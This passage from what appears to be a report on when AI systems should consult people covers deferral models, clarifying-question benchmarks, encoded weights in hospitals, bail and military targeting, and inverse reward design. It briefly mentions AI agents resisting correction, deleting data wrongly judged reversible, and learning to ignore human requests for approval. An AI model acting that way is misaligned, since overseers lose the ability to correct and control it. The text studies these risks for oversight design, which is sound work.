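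A more basic limitation is that the robot in the game already aims at the person's good. The result shows why such a robot would accept correction if it were uncertain about what that good is. It doesn't show that a system would accept correction if it pursued a proxy objective and were uncertain only about how to achieve it.

The game also assumes that the person can rank the options. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of someone comparing risotto recipes who may not be able to tell two similar amounts of butter apart. When she can't choose, they treat her answer as both options, with a small penalty for imprecision. A machine that is certain the options are too close for her to rank should not ask her. If the machine is uncertain, the decision to ask can depend on whether it judges her reply by the worse or the better option.

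The choice is harder when a person has several aims and no single scale for comparing them, as when a patient wants both a longer life and less pain. The machine can then rule out an option only if another is better in the relevant respects. Often neither of two options is better in this way, so the choice stays open. A recommendation based on a single score would hide that somebody still has to choose.

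### Learning to defer

So far the robot has known how often the person makes mistakes. In practice, an organisation has to estimate this from past cases, and she may do well on some kinds of case and badly on others. Learning to defer is a way of training a model both to make decisions and to predict when the person will make better ones. Its loss function is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-r_i)\,\ell(f_i,y_i)+r_i\big(\ell(m_i,y_i)+c\big)\Big].$$

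For each past case $i$, $f_i$ is the model's decision, $m_i$ is the person's, and $y_i$ is the outcome. The function $\ell$ gives the loss from a decision, using the organisation's weights, and $c$ is the loss added by consulting the person. The value of $r_i$ is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides for itself. The total includes the loss from the model's decision in each case it keeps, and the loss from the person's decision plus $c$ in each case it hands over. Training adjusts both the decisions and the deferrals to reduce this total. Ideally, the model defers whenever the person's expected loss plus $c$ is lower than its own expected loss.

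Suppose that, for patients with stomach bleeds on an ordinary day, missing a serious bleed counts as a loss of 20 and a needless admission as a loss of 1. At every level of risk, the doctor misses 2% of serious bleeds and needlessly admits 40% of the other patients. Her expected loss is then 0.4 per patient, and consulting her adds 0.1, for a total of 0.5. If the model decides alone, its expected loss for a patient with risk $p$ is $20p$ if it discharges the patient and $1-p$ if it admits them. Both exceed 0.5 when the risk is between 2.5% and 50%, so those patients should go to the doctor. The model can discharge patients below that range and admit those above it without consulting her.

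Her help is most valuable when the model's probability is near the decision threshold of 4.8%. Sending her the cases closest to 50% would be simpler, but it would be a mistake here. At 50% risk, admitting the patient is clearly right, since discharging him has an expected loss of 10. Even near the threshold, her help is valuable only if her errors differ enough from the model's, which is why the training data must include her decisions.

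The data requirements are demanding because each past case needs the recorded inputs, the reviewer's decision and the outcome. Outcomes are often missing for one of the possible decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The reviewer's past decisions must also resemble the ones she will make later. If she used to work alone but will now see the model's recommendation, the old records may misstate how much she adds. Once the system is running, it will collect her decisions only on the cases it sends her, so a hospital that wants to notice improvements or new weaknesses should keep sending her a random sample of the rest.

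Weights and limits create a further problem. Like ExpertTest, the loss function penalizes a doctor for discharging a seriously ill patient who refused to stay. A model trained on many such cases could learn that she performs badly with reluctant patients and stop sending them to her, although their refusals are the ones that most need to reach the system. The designer has to remove these cases from the training data or record refusal as a limit.

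Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, apply a related idea to AI agents, training a small controller to predict when a question to the user will improve the result. The user supplies information but the agent still makes the decision, so this is not quite learning to defer. From the same point in a conversation, they run the agent several times after it asks a particular question, and several times without making it ask. The difference in average success is the measured gain from the question, $\hat g$. The controller's prediction is $f$, and training minimises the average of

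$$(f-\hat g)^2.$$

The agent then asks the question with the highest predicted gain, if that gain is above zero. Suppose it must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline he prefers would reveal something about him but could not affect the choice.

In tests with a small language model, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings, up to 13.2 percentage points above the best alternative. Retraining the controller as the agent improved also worked better than leaving it fixed, because an agent that guesses better needs some answers less. The method depends on replaying the same conversation with and without a question, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible in a setting like a hospital, where the same patient can't be treated both ways from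 the same starting point.

### Rules for irreversible and high-stakes actions

Many organisations use fixed rules instead. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, advises them to set checkpoints where an AI agent needs a person's approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, or boundaries the user has defined. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

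The off-switch example shows why it is sensible to refer irreversible actions to a person. If the user could undo the bad action, reducing the loss from 30 to 3, the system would achieve 7.4 on average by acting alone. Asking a user with perfect judgment would still yield 8, so asking would add only 0.6 instead of 6. This assumes that somebody notices the mistake in time to undo it.

Rules also work for disasters that a model can't learn to recognise because they appear once in its training data or not at all. A run of 300 actions without a disaster is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. If a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, that rate means an average loss of 10 per action. A rule can cover such an action from the first day, and an overconfident estimate of $U$ will not override it. But if the agent itself decides which actions count as irreversible, its overconfidence can still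 defeat the rule. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes there is a backup will classify a deletion as reversible. It is safer to have the rule applied by the software that carries out the agent's commands.

Fixed rules, such as sending every irreversible action to a reviewer, don't account for whether the reviewer can improve the decision. Sending an email is irreversible, but if one routine email in 1,000 does 5 units of harm, even a reviewer who catches every harmful one prevents an average of only 0.005 units per email, so reviewing them all wastes her time. The same rule may miss an agent that does damage through many small, reversible changes. Sending a reviewer high-stakes cases also does no good if she lacks the facts or expertise to judge them.

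Limits on what a system may do without consent need a rule, even when the estimated value of asking is low, because accurately predicting that a patient will agree is no substitute for his consent. It is therefore sensible to apply rules first, for these limits and for rare, severe harms, and to use estimates of the value of asking for all other decisions.

### Which missing information matters

A system that consults a person must also choose what to ask. Several 2026 studies remove information from AI agents' tasks and examine which omissions do the most harm.

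Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which details in reports of software faults were associated with an agent's success. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of 700 incomplete reports, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete. Details of the error, such as the crash message, had the strongest association with success, followed by guidance on how to make the repair. A description of what the program should have done had a weaker association. The margins of error overlap, so the order is only suggestive, but it makes sense that an error message helps an agent find the faulty code.

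In other kinds of work, different missing information matters. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete versions of tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use. In the tool-use tasks, missing constraints hurt performance most for four of the five models. All five could do most of these tasks with full instructions, but they succeeded on only 31% to 37% when a constraint was missing. Constraints here include thresholds and budgets as well as prohibitions. For example, an instruction to book "a reasonable flight" leaves out how much the user is willing to pay.

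When the agents could ask a simulated user about these constraints, their success rates rose by 29 to 45 percentage points. The gain was much larger than for missing limits in AM-Bench, probably because an agent can't finish these tasks correctly without the budget or the cut-off, so it has more reason to ask.

A vague detail in an instruction can be worse than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when given a phrase such as "the file", but when the detail was deleted altogether, the gap was sometimes obvious enough that they asked about it.

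How much a gap matters also depends on the user's goal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. The assistant may therefore need to ask what the picture is for before it can tell which details to ask about.

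### Questions that users can answer

Some questions are about useful information that the user doesn't have. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared questions from two models with the original, complete fault reports, and counted a question as answerable if the report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or try, such as an error message, a version number or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings or the effects of rewriting it. The reports only approximate what real users know, since a user may know more than she wrote or may have forgotten some of it.

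They then trained a small model to ask questions that were relevant, answerable and not repetitive. On 250 incomplete reports, its questions led to results about as good as those of a much larger model, GPT-5, with fewer questions:

| Source of questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained without the reward for answerability | 2.5 | 24.4% |
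| Small model with full training | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 0 | 41.6% |

Without the reward for answerability, the small model's questions were barely better than asking nothing. Even with full training, only about 37% of its questions were answerable.

### How often agents ask, and why more questions may not help

Agents differ widely in how readily they ask the user questions. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, which used models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of runs on the tool-use tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of those runs and never asked in the software tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 percentage points on the tool-use tasks when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question.

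A line in the agent's instructions can change this behaviour. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and counted its questions over 300 runs of the tool-use tasks. They also measured the improvement in the average share of checkpoints the agent passed.

| Description of the user | Questions | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
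| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. Whether those last 80 questions are worth asking depends on how much each question disrupts the user's work, which the study did not measure. A company could estimate this for its own staff by measuring how long they take to answer and return to what they were doing.

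More recent models asked questions much less often in a test whose tasks were not designed to be impossible without an answer. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. A language model played the users, who ranged from experts to retired people and rephrased each task in their own words. Across 3,330 runs, the models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

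Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. On the rephrased tasks, the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so the extra questions didn't help. When the user gave the original instructions for tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user's answers added constraints those instructions didn't contain. The scoring may explain part of that fall, since it still used the original instructions and could penalise an agent for doing what the user had just asked.

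Among the runs that scored lower than the same model did with the original instructions, 60% went wrong after the agent had tried to follow what the user said. Only 17% lost points solely because of something the user never mentioned, so missing information was not the main problem in these tasks. Asking the user a question doesn't help an agent that already has the information but acts on it incorrectly. In another 11% of these runs, the user had asked the agent to stop for a draft or a review, and the scoring counted the unfinished task as a failure. Training agents on such scores would teach them to ignore requests for human approval.

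All these results come from simulated users, who never get tired or annoyed. Pranav M R and colleagues tested their assistant on 76 real people, who each tried to reproduce six pictures by describing them to an image generator. The assistant asked questions about each description, and participants could stop answering at any time. In half the rounds the assistant was an ordinary small language model, and in the other half it was a version the researchers had trained by hiding details from it and rewarding it for recovering them through questions.

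With the trained version, participants answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and produced pictures somewhat closer to the originals. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The drop in the number of questions therefore overstates how much effort the training saved them.

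## Writing priorities, risk tolerance and limits into the system

Some of the questions a system could ask have the same answer every time, such as how bad a missed bleed is compared with a needless admission. Organisations have five main ways of settling such questions in advance and writing the answers into the system:

| What goes into the system | Who supplies it, and how | What it captures | What it loses | How failure shows |
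|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cost ratio, which sets the threshold | Whoever answers for the outcomes compares numbers of each mistake | How much of one harm to accept to avoid another | Differences between cases with the same outcome label | Overrides pile up on one side of the threshold |
| A hard constraint | A patient, legislature or commander names what is forbidden | Rights and refusals that no benefit should outweigh | Exceptions that nobody foresaw | No permitted action remains, or staff work around the rule |
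| A ranking of aims | Managers put the aims in order | Which aim wins in a conflict | How much of the lower aim is worth giving up | Tiny gains on one aim cause large losses on another |
| A preference model | Many people choose between pairs of options | Preferences that people can show more easily than state | The reasons for the choices | Strange choices in unfamiliar situations |
| A written policy that an AI system interprets | Policymakers write instructions in ordinary language | Reasons and exceptions | A fixed meaning | Similar cases get different answers |

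### From choices to a threshold

The cost ratio of 20 in the hospital example was illustrative. To find its own figure, a hospital could ask each member of a committee which is worse, one missed serious bleed or some number of needless admissions. The questioner should first describe both, including the chance of death after a missed bleed and the length of a typical needless stay, or each member will imagine something different. Suppose a senior doctor gives these answers:

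| Needless admissions compared with one missed bleed | Which she considers worse |
|---|---|
| 5 | The missed bleed |
| 10 | The missed bleed |
| 20 | The missed bleed |
| 30 | The needless admissions |
| 50 | The needless admissions |

Her ratio is between 20 and 30, so the threshold for admission is between 1/31 and 1/21, or 3.2% and 4.8%. Asking her about 25 admissions would narrow the range further.

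Some inconsistencies are obvious. If she had called the missed bleed worse than 30 needless admissions but better than 20, at least one answer would be a mistake. Others appear only when the questioner asks the question differently. Suppose she also says that on an ordinary day she would admit a patient at 10% risk and send home one at 8%. That implies a ratio between 9 and 11.5, far below her first answer. She may have been picturing a crowded ward, or 8% may sound small to her. The questioner should show her the conflict and let her decide which answer to keep, since an average of the two might match neither view.

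The hospital can check how much the conflict matters by counting last year's patients with risks between 3.2% and 10%, since the conflict could affect only those patients.

Disagreement between members is harder to resolve. If one member's ratio is 10 and another's is 50, the average ratio is 30, which gives a threshold of 3.2%. But averaging their separate thresholds, 9.1% and 2.0%, gives 5.5%, which implies a ratio of about 17. Neither calculation is more correct, so someone with authority has to choose a number and take responsibility for it.

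### Constraints, rankings, learned preferences and written policies

Ranking aims avoids the need to set a ratio between them, but a strict ranking has extreme results. If a hospital ranks avoiding missed bleeds above saving beds, its system will admit a patient with a 0.1% risk of a bleed, because any reduction in missed bleeds outranks any number of beds. The usual fix is to treat the first aim as satisfied below some level of risk, such as 2%, but someone still has to choose that number.

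Hard constraints suit cases like a patient's refusal, where the size of the benefit doesn't matter, but they work badly for scarce resources. A rule that the ward may never exceed 100% occupancy could leave the system with no permitted action when a patient with a 60% risk arrives. The rule also hides a weight, because when the ward is full it places a higher value on the next bed than on any patient's safety.

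Preference models estimate weights from many choices. A common version gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the model sets A's score 0.85 above B's. The gap is the same whether ten people all waver between the two or seven firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. A designer who wants to know whether the minority has a serious objection must look at the individual answers.

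Real decisions, such as judges' overrides, are also hard to learn from because they reflect both the facts of the case and the weight the person gives to different outcomes. Hypothetical choices that state the risk avoid this problem, although people may answer them less carefully than they would decide a real case.

A written policy can include reasons and exceptions that are hard to express as numbers. Some coding agents use one to check permissions, and a hospital might use one to tell an AI system to "prefer admission for patients who live alone unless they have reliable help nearby". The system then has to decide what counts as reliable, and a new version of the model may decide differently. The hospital can detect such changes by keeping a set of cases that its staff have decided and rerunning the system on them whenever the model or the policy's wording changes.

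### The matrix behind a bail recommendation

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which gives defendants one score from 1 to 6 for their risk of missing court and another for their risk of new criminal activity. A separate grid, called a release matrix, converts each pair of scores into a recommended level of supervision. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the assessment, advises each jurisdiction to create its own matrix with a team that includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and pretrial and victim services staff.

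The grid applies only after a judge has decided to release someone, because the law determines who is eligible for detention. The team decides how to treat special cases. Someone with no criminal record who faces a charge of serious violence will have low scores, so many jurisdictions recommend more supervision for such charges. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* raises a defendant by one risk level if the assessment flags potential violence. APPR advises teams to limit exceptions, because too many would displace the rule.

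A new team has to fill in the grid before it knows how often local defendants with each score miss court or commit crimes, so each box combines a value judgment with a guess about those rates. Suppose a team recommends monthly check-ins for people with a certain score because it expects 30% of them to fail, but only 15% do. The team may want to drop the check-ins even though its tolerance for risk has not changed. Evidence about what works can also lead a team to change the grid. According to APPR, court reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30% to 50%, while two studies found that monitoring low-risk people did not help or made their results worse.

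The choice of cut-off can depart far from existing practice, as it did in Kentucky. From March 2011, the state's pretrial officers used a 12-question checklist to give each defendant a score from 0 to 24. They told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. This recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting release without money in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching past practice would have applied only to scores below 4, but the legislature, which was trying to reduce jail costs, set the cut-off at 14.

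### What the recommendation changed

The Kentucky law did not change how risk was calculated, so Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendations. She used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, excluding offences for which police had to stop making arrests under the same law. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%. It did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

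That 50% is the effect of the whole policy change, which also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she attributes an increase of 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off to the recommendation itself. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge would have learned almost nothing new from hearing that they were low risk, yet lenient bail for them also rose by about 15 points.

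Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed how much an error harms the judge's reputation. The public can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Suppose the expected harm to a judge's reputation is 1 if she requires money, and the harm from misconduct after a lenient decision is 5. She will be lenient when the risk of misconduct is below 20%. If she can tell critics that she followed the legislature's recommendation, the second harm might fall to 3, and she will be lenient up to a risk of 33%. She would then release a defendant with a 25% risk without requiring money, although her estimate of his risk is the same.

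The data fit this account, but they do not measure blame. They would look similar if judges accepted the legislature's priorities as legitimate, or disliked having to give a reason for an override. The last explanation seems the weakest, because saying "flight risk" on the phone was enough of a reason. Under all three explanations, the recommendation affects the judge's decision without telling her anything new about the defendant.

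The judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered, and they departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. In slides on the same study, Albright reports that Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail after the law, and that the gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

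More lenient bail does not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, with wide variation between judges, possibly because some of the people released without payment would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. A legislature that wants to reduce the jail population should therefore measure that population directly instead of counting how often judges follow its advice.

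### When a recommendation drowns out what the person knows

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the same kind of pressure on someone who shares the organisation's aims and has private information. In their model, a mistake costs the person more if she made it by going against the recommendation. Applied to the hospital, her threshold after a recommendation to admit becomes

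$$t=\frac{c_{\text{needless}}}{c_{\text{needless}}+c_{\text{missed}}+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra cost to her of a missed bleed when the system had advised admission. With costs of 1 and 20 and a $\Delta$ of 20, her threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. Suppose the system recommends admission, but she learns something that lowers the patient's risk to 3%. By the hospital's weights she should send him home, at an expected cost of 0.6 instead of 0.97. She admits him to protect herself, and what she learned has no effect.

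McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger $\Delta$ makes people follow recommendations more and never improves the organisation's results. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. They suggest giving the distorting recommendation less often and having the system return "don't know" in borderline cases, so that people can use their own information freely. These results come from a theoretical model, and the size of $\Delta$ in a real hospital or court is not yet known.

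They also show that a good recommendation can differ from a good automated decision even when $\Delta$ is zero. In one example, the person and the machine each hold half of the relevant information. With the hospital's costs, a machine deciding alone should play safe whenever it estimates the risk to be above 4.8%, but a machine advising a person should recommend playing safe only above 50%, because the person will apply the cost ratio herself when she combines the advice with what she knows. Designers who turn an automated decision into a recommendation, or the reverse, should therefore not assume that the old threshold still fits.

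Whether pressure to follow recommendations is harmful depends on what the person would otherwise contribute. In the model, this pressure suppresses useful facts, but in Kentucky it moved judges towards the legislature's weights and away from decisions that may have reflected fear of blame. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that recommendations may matter most when policymakers' goals differ from the incentives of front-line staff. An organisation can try to get the benefit without losing useful facts by setting the weights centrally and promising not to penalise staff who override a recommendation because of a recorded fact.

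### A number for civilian harm

Military planners can also set a weight in advance by stating how many civilian deaths they will tolerate in a strike on a given kind of target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and the secretary had approved them all.

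The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A numerical limit on civilian deaths can settle much of that comparison for a whole class of targets before anyone looks at a particular strike. The reviewer still has to confirm the target's identity and the number of civilians nearby. But if the limit is 15 and staff treat it as permission, they will approve a strike expected to kill 14 civilians even if the target is barely worth attacking or will be alone an hour later. A limit preserves the reviewer's judgment only if the procedure still requires her to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage.

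Identification errors also change what the number means. If one target in ten is misidentified, 100 strikes that each kill 15 bystanders will kill 1,500 bystanders to reach 90 real targets. Nobody approved the resulting ratio of nearly 17 bystanders for each real target.

Yuval Abraham's investigation *Lavender*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, alleged that Israel used a system of this kind in its war in Gaza. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was male, although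 the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that it did not use AI to identify militants. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it assessed each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm individually. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order of October 7, 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians per strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

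The evidence for numerical limits is therefore stronger than the evidence about how carefully reviewers worked, which the two sides dispute. If the officers' account is right, the reviewers supplied no weights and few facts. The order also shows how quickly an encoded weight can change. One high-level decision altered how much harm was tolerated in every later strike, without requiring each officer to become more willing to accept civilian deaths.

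A limit on civilian harm does not establish who is being targeted. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he wants a person to keep the decision in close ground combat. He points out that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. His argument is mainly about the facts of a particular case, which his own mistake shows an experienced person can also get wrong.

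### What US policy asks of commanders

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department, people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive's 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counted civilian harm as unintended engagement if it went beyond levels consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the "commander's intent". The 2023 directive sets no general number for tolerated civilian deaths, so any number would come from those rules or from the commander.

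The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and the important human judgment comes when someone authorises force before deployment. On that reading, the commander contributes mainly by setting weights and limits in advance. She has to foresee the situations the weapon will encounter, because she may be unable to correct it later.

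The phrase "appropriate levels" lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would add detail by requiring human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also set a hard constraint by banning the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill proposed to include.

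CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Anyone designing a system to comply with it should check for a newer version.

### Treating the coded objective as evidence

A commander or a hospital committee can choose weights only for the situations it has in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat its coded objective as evidence about what the designers wanted in those situations, and remain uncertain about what they wanted in others. In their example, designers write a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. They forget about lava because there is none where they test the robot. A robot that simply maximizes this reward may later walk straight through lava,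 because the reward doesn't penalize it.

The method uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(w^{*}\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\,P(w^{*})$$

Here $w^{*}$ stands for the weights the designers intended, $\tilde w$ for the weights they coded and $\tilde M$ for the environment they had in mind. The term $P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)$ is the probability that designers who intended $w^{*}$ would have coded $\tilde w$ for that environment. It is high when $\tilde w$ leads to behaviour they would like there. Designers who hate lava and designers who don't mind it would write the same reward for a world without lava, so the robot can't tell from the code which kind wrote it. A robot that plans cautiously will therefore go around any lava it meets.

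The hospital's system could apply the same reasoning. Suppose its designers tested it only on days with free beds and gave a needless admission a weight of 1. On its first crowded day, the system assigns equal probabilities to the designers wanting a weight of 1 and a weight of 4. For a patient at 10% risk, discharge has an expected loss of 2.0 whichever weight is right. Admission has an expected loss of 0.9 if the right weight is 1 and 3.6 if it is 4, an average of 2.25. Without more information, the system should discharge him. If it first gets the right weight from someone with authority over it, it can admit him if the weight is 1 and discharge him if it is 4, for an average loss of 1.45. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.55, and the answer will also apply to the next patient.

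Caution alone would have been a poor guide here. A system that minimizes the worst-case expected cost would discharge the patient, because 2.0 is less than 3.6, but few doctors would call that the cautious choice. The method also requires that the system have data on occupancy and that its designers allow for the possibility that a needless admission could be worse on some days. If either is missing, the system will apply the old weight with no allowance for uncertainty.

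### When to reopen the weights, and who should do it

An organisation should review its encoded weights on a fixed date, and sooner if any of these things happens:

- **The system meets conditions that the people who set the weights did not consider.** A crowded ward is an example, and so is a new group of patients.
- **Resources change.** APPR advises teams to revise their matrix when pretrial services grow or shrink, because the recommended supervision may no longer be available or worth its cost.
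- **Overrides lean one way.** If doctors keep discharging patients just above the threshold and their recorded reasons contain no new facts, they probably disagree with the ratio.
- **The scoring method changes.** A cut-off of 14 points on one checklist may represent a different risk on the next, so keeping the number the same can change the policy.
- **Someone bears a harm that the outcome list omits.** In the hospital, this could be a patient waiting for a bed.

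Analysts can correct a probability themselves, but a change in the weights should go back to whoever had the authority to set them. For Kentucky's cut-off, that was the legislature. Front-line staff should be able to trigger a review, since they see the failures first, but an individual doctor or judge should not be able to change the ratio for everyone. The software supplier should not be able to change it either, even if it chose the default setting.

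In an emergency, a weight may need to change faster than a committee can act. A duty manager could then be allowed to raise the weight on a needless admission within a stated range, with the change expiring after a day unless the committee renews it. For every weight, the organisation should record the question it asked, who answered, and which facts they assumed. Without that record, a later committee looking at a threshold of 4.8% can't tell whether its predecessors cared greatly about missed bleeds or expected the ward to have empty beds.

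## Designing the review so that the person's information reaches the decision

Once a hospital has coded its weights, a reviewing doctor can still add mainly facts about the case, such as a patient's use of blood thinners, and an occasional refusal. But these facts may not improve the decision. She may combine them badly with the system's output, or the output may lead her to stop looking before she finds them. Both can happen even if she is careful and fully shares the hospital's goals.

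### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83% if the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently. But if both reacted to the same shadow on the same scan, the second flag leaves the probability at 6.5%.

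The paper also works out when this mistake makes advice harmful. In its model, a person and a system each estimate a quantity from some of the clues in a common pool. Suppose she has ten clues and the system has five, four of which are among her ten. Her general knowledge is worth another ten. Counting precision in units of ten clues, her general knowledge has precision $\tau_0=1$, her own clues $\tau_H=1$ and the system's estimate $\tau_A=0.5$. The overlap $\lambda$, the share of the system's clues that she already has, is 0.8. If she treats the system's estimate as independent of her own, her average squared error is

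$$L=\frac{1}{S}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the three precisions, here 2.5. The factor $1/S$ is the error she would have if the two estimates really were independent, and the bracket increases it to allow for the overlap. Her error comes to 0.528. Working alone, she would have an error of 0.500, and if she allowed for the overlap correctly, the advice would reduce it to 0.493. The system offered her one new clue, and her estimate got worse.

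The system's advice helps a person, however weak the system is, when she already has fewer than half of its clues. Above half, advice from a weak system does harm. At an overlap of 0.8, the system would need more than 12 clues to help her, and by then it would do better working alone. These thresholds assume that she ignores the overlap entirely, which real people may not do. The paper suggests training systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has.

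### Advice that leads people to gather fewer facts

A doctor who has just read a confident recommendation may order fewer tests. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that this can make decisions worse even when the advice is flawless and the doctor is perfectly rational.

In one example, a treatment is worth 3 to patients with severe disease (10% of the total), 1 to those with mild disease (30%), and −3 to those it would harm (60%). Withholding treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor tests patients before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, but testing takes time and effort equivalent to 0.244, leaving a net value of 0.120. Now an AI system identifies every severe case, and she treats those patients. With no chance of finding a severe case among the others, testing them is no longer worth the effort, so she sends them home untested. Her decisions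 are now worth only 0.300, a fall of 17.6%, and the patients with mild disease go untreated. The doctor is better off, because her net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 when she no longer spends effort on testing.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as a serious bleed or a minor one, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions by changing how much people investigate. With more possibilities, advice can also misdirect effort. In another of their examples, people given a hint that a case is probably routine pay less attention to telling three urgent categories apart, although the loss is under 1%.

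These mathematical results don't show how often doctors behave this way, but they do identify behavior a hospital can measure. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, record reviews and other checks as well as final decisions. If doctors open far fewer patient records after they start using a system, the hospital should find out whether reading those records used to change decisions.

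### How people combine advice with private information

People seem to use advice in much the same way whether or not they have information the system lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) report an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

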